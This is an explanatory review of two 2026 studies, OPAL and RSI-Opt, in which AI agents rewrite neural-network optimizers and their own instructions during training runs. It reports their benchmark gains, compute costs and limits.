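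In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve learning with OPAL, a system that lets an agent rewrite the optimizer during a training run. The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, writes one program to measure what is happening in the network and another to update the weights. In one run, it noticed that some weights had values near 15, where the number format has steps of 0.0625 and small updates would be lost to rounding, so it switched those weights to a more precise method. In another, it concluded that a constant learning rate was mostly making the weights fluctuate at a fixed noise level, so it made the final learning-rate cut earlier.

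OPAL usually beat standard recipes that nobody had tuned for the task. The test on a 125-million-parameter model trained on Amharic text was the most informative because Bai and colleagues also tuned the standard recipe.

| Training method | Bits per sentence on new text (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Published AdamW recipe | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from that recipe | 81.11 |
| AdamW with the best of four learning rates | 80.89 |
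| OPAL, starting from the tuned recipe | 80.73 |

The published learning rate was 20 times too low. Raising it and changing the weight decay produced 94% of the total improvement without an agent. OPAL found most of this gain in one run, while the learning-rate search took four, so OPAL can save a developer trial runs. Once the recipe was good, the agent added only 0.2%. Gains were also small on the heavily tuned modded-nanogpt benchmark. Most of the experiments ran just once.

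OPAL improved accuracy as well as training speed in a test where 10% of the training images had wrong labels. The network memorized fewer of the wrong labels than it did with AdamW on the same data, and its accuracy on new images was 78.6%. AdamW reached 73.5% at the end of training, and 77.5% when the researchers averaged its weights. OPAL achieved its result by raising the learning rate and averaging weights from different points in the run, both of which are known techniques.

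Whether OPAL saves compute depends on whether one counts dollars or operations. In an image-generation run, the agent's roughly 100 decisions cost $6.42, compared with about $510 for the chips. But Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the agent is so large that the method would be impractical if its operations were counted. The agent's share of the total would be smaller in a larger training run, but they have not yet adapted the software to models spread across many chips.

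OPAL starts each run without memory of earlier ones. In *RSI-Opt*, Lu, Sun and Lin (2026) added a second agent that reads the records of finished runs and rewrites the first agent's instructions, notes and library of code. They ran this for five generations on a small image classifier, an image generator and a GPT with 34 million parameters, and scored each result by how many standard deviations better it was than the ordinary recipe. With Claude Opus 5.5, the average score on these three tasks rose from 10.5 to 14.3. Repeated runs of the ordinary recipe varied very little, so a large score can mean a small improvement. For the GPT, ten standard deviations would be 0.08 nats on a loss of 4.48.

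The lessons carried over unevenly. With GPT-5.5 as the first agent, the average score on six unfamiliar tasks rose from −0.4 to 3.1. Claude Opus 5.5 improved on four of the six, but its average fell. On the unfamiliar machine learning tasks, performance peaked in an early generation and then declined as the notes became more specialized. Lu, Sun and Lin did not test whether inheriting notes works better than spending the same effort on independent attempts.

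Both systems help the network do better with the same number of updates, mainly by choosing and adjusting methods that people had already invented. Neither has produced a general optimizer that beats a well-tuned Muon or SOAP on large models. Agents can try far more ideas than people, but gains in tiny experiments often don't carry over to large models, as Magic found. If a convincing test takes 1% of the compute of a frontier run, a hundred tests take as much as the run itself, however quickly an agent thinks of ideas.
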